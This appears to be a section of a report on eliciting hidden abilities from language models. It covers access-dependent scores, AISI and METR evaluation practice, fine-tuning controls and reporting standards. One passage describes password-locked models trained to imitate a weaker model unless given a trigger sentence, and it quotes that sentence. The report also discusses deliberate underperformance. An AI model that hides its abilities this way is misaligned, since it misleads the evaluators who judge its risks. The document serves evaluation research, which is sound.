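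People can also use the idea of competence to excuse any failure. If every wrong answer might be a slip in performance, no test can show that a model lacks an ability. A claim of competence is testable only if it specifies the conditions under which the model should succeed.

Timing failures show why those conditions matter. The anxious student's nerves are separate from what the student knows, and they may pass. The order of a transformer's layers is a permanent part of the system, so it limits the model whenever the model answers directly. The model can often get around this limit by writing a few words first, so whether to count the limit as part of its ability depends on whether it will be allowed to write before answering.

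### How the score depends on access

The invented question about the Varnholt Library, whose architect was born in Linz, can illustrate this. The table gives invented accuracies for five kinds of access to the same model.

| Access | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User with one prompt | The user reads the first direct answer | 3% |
| User who retries | The user asks ten times and can recognise the right answer | 26% |
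| User who rephrases | The user asks for the architect, then for that person's birthplace | 88% |
| Agent with a large thinking budget | The model reasons before it answers | 95% |
| Someone able to fine-tune | The model trains on other two-fact questions, then answers directly | 60% |

The 26% for the user who retries assumes ten independent attempts (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A user who can't recognise the right answer might pick the most common of the ten, which would almost always be Vienna. The user who rephrases does better because the model then needs to recall only one fact at a time, but the user is doing part of the work.

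The right score depends on the decision. A company whose product has to reply at once should expect the direct score, 3%. Someone assessing misuse should assume that a determined person will let the model think, which gives 95%. Overseers who rely on reading the model's reasoning also need the direct score, because it shows what the model can do without writing any reasoning. The average of the five scores, 54%, doesn't fit any of these situations.

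Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability covers what prompts can bring out, and they acknowledge that it leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit. That definition may be enough for a model that people can reach only through an API without fine-tuning. If anyone can download the weights, an estimate should also cover abilities that fine-tuning can elicit.

### Elicitation in practice

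Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage planning, provide tools such as a command line or internet access, or generate many answers and choose the best. They can also build the model into a program that lets it revise its work, or have several copies criticise each other. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computation.

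Only part of that gain comes from better access to what the model has stored. A search tool brings in new facts, and a program that checks answers performs part of the task. A tester who wants to know what the model has stored should therefore report results with and without tools separately.

AISI's checklist for researchers includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, preventing data leakage and fixing egregious failures. AISI's researchers also share negative results with one another to avoid repeating failed experiments. Malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so AISI uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to what different actors could achieve.

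Elicitation can also lead testers to overestimate a model. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an example protocol for measuring risks from autonomous systems and suggests that its elicitation guidelines could help with any capability evaluation. The accompanying guide warns that an estimate may be too high if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious. Testers can easily dismiss timing failures this way because the model may succeed once it can think before answering, but these failures are a real limit wherever the model has to answer at once.

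Even good elicitation can't show the limit of a model's ability if the tasks are too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not set an upper bound on its capabilities with these tasks. Using other evidence as well, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

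In its later summaries, METR states what access it had and what it tried to find out. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background information about trends and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days of API access with visible reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) assessed whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but did not try to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both summaries appeared in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

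### Models with a known hidden ability

Testers usually can't tell whether elicitation has found all of a model's abilities, because they don't know what those abilities are. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the training prompts without it contained a wrong password, so that the models would learn to answer well only when given the right one.

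The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, and compared the results with the models' accuracy when given the password. The main experiments tested models with about seven billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU.

Fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less information. Putting a correctly solved MMLU question in the prompt didn't unlock the ability, so a tester who used only such prompts would have missed it. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked performance in others too, although this varied on MMLU.

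Weaker demonstrations recovered less of the capability. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B, but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation by Anthropic, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test for dangerous capabilities.

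Another experiment used no good demonstrations and instead rewarded the locked models for right answers. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the models rarely produced a right answer to reward.

Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to recover. In a toy task, small models trained with the password from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the ability as models that learned the task first and were locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their results are weaker evidence about unintended failures than about deliberate ones. A model that underperforms on purpose can give the same wrong answers as one that fails to access what it knows. *The Elicitation Game* also tests elicitation on password-locked models, and notes that people have sometimes drawn out latent capabilities long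 after a model's release.

A locked model can already do the whole task and needs only the right trigger. A model with a timing failure may have no working route from the question to the answer within one forward pass, so fine-tuning would have to build one, which it can fail to do. For example, the models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned could combine new pairs of invented facts only by thinking before they answered. A tester who tried only fine-tuning with direct answers would have wrongly concluded that the models could not combine these facts at all.

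### Whether fine-tuning reveals or teaches

Fine-tuning changes the parameters that store a model's knowledge, so a right answer afterwards may reflect something the model has just learned. If the training examples include the fact that Ada Brenning was born in Linz, the answer "Linz" is not evidence that the model knew it before. Fine-tuning can also store a known fact in a different part of the model, as Zhang and colleagues did when they taught it to the upper layers.

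The number of examples helps distinguish ability the model already had from ability it learned from the examples. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so a large gain from a single demonstration must come mostly from existing ability. A gain that appears only after thousands of examples could come from either.

Training on poor answers is another useful control because it tests whether the quality of the demonstrations matters. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The answers were too poor to explain this improvement, so the training must have partly undone the lock. Good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

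For questions about stored facts, testers should keep the test's people, places and answers out of the training examples. They also need control questions that depend on a fact the model can't know. Suppose fine-tuning raises direct accuracy from 3% to 60% on questions where the model knows both facts, but only from 2% to 4% on the control questions. The training has helped the model use facts it had already stored. But it may also have taught the model how to chain them, so testers can credit the 60% only to the fine-tuned model.

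Some training seems to improve a model's access to its knowledge without adding much to that knowledge. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuned versions did better on tests of their outputs, but the results from their hidden states hardly changed. These tests covered grammar and concepts, so the result may not hold for facts.

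### Safety judgements that depend on limited capabilities

A safety review may conclude that a model poses little risk because it isn't capable enough to do much harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR how much risk misaligned Anthropic models posed. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report.

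If capability tests have underestimated models, a failed test is less reassuring than it seems. Failure to answer directly is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model will be able to think before answering when people use it. Failure that persists through thinking, retries and fine-tuning is much stronger evidence, though another method might still succeed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts its argument about misalignment from the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but it lists among its limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

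The choice of score matters most when a model is close to a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a case like this, a model could fall below a threshold on its default score and above it on its best.

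### What to include in the report

Testers can make their results more credible by deciding on the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring before they start. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering such plans in advance and reporting the results. For a test of whether a model can use what it knows, the report should state:

- whose access the test represents, such as a user with one prompt or a developer who can fine-tune the model
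- the model version, the exact prompts and their order, the thinking budget, any tools, and whether the model could have used hidden reasoning
- the default score from one ordinary prompt next to the best score, with the number of prompts, attempts and training examples it took to reach the best one
- the score for each fact on its own
- how the testers chose the best method, and how well it worked on new questions that played no part in the choice
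- the results of the controls, including plain retries and questions the model can't know, and any correction for lucky answers
- for fine-tuning, what the training examples contained and what happened after training on poor answers
- the margin of error, the methods nobody tried, and whether the tasks were hard enough to show an upper limit
- which failures remain unexplained, described as "no method we tried succeeded" unless there is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge
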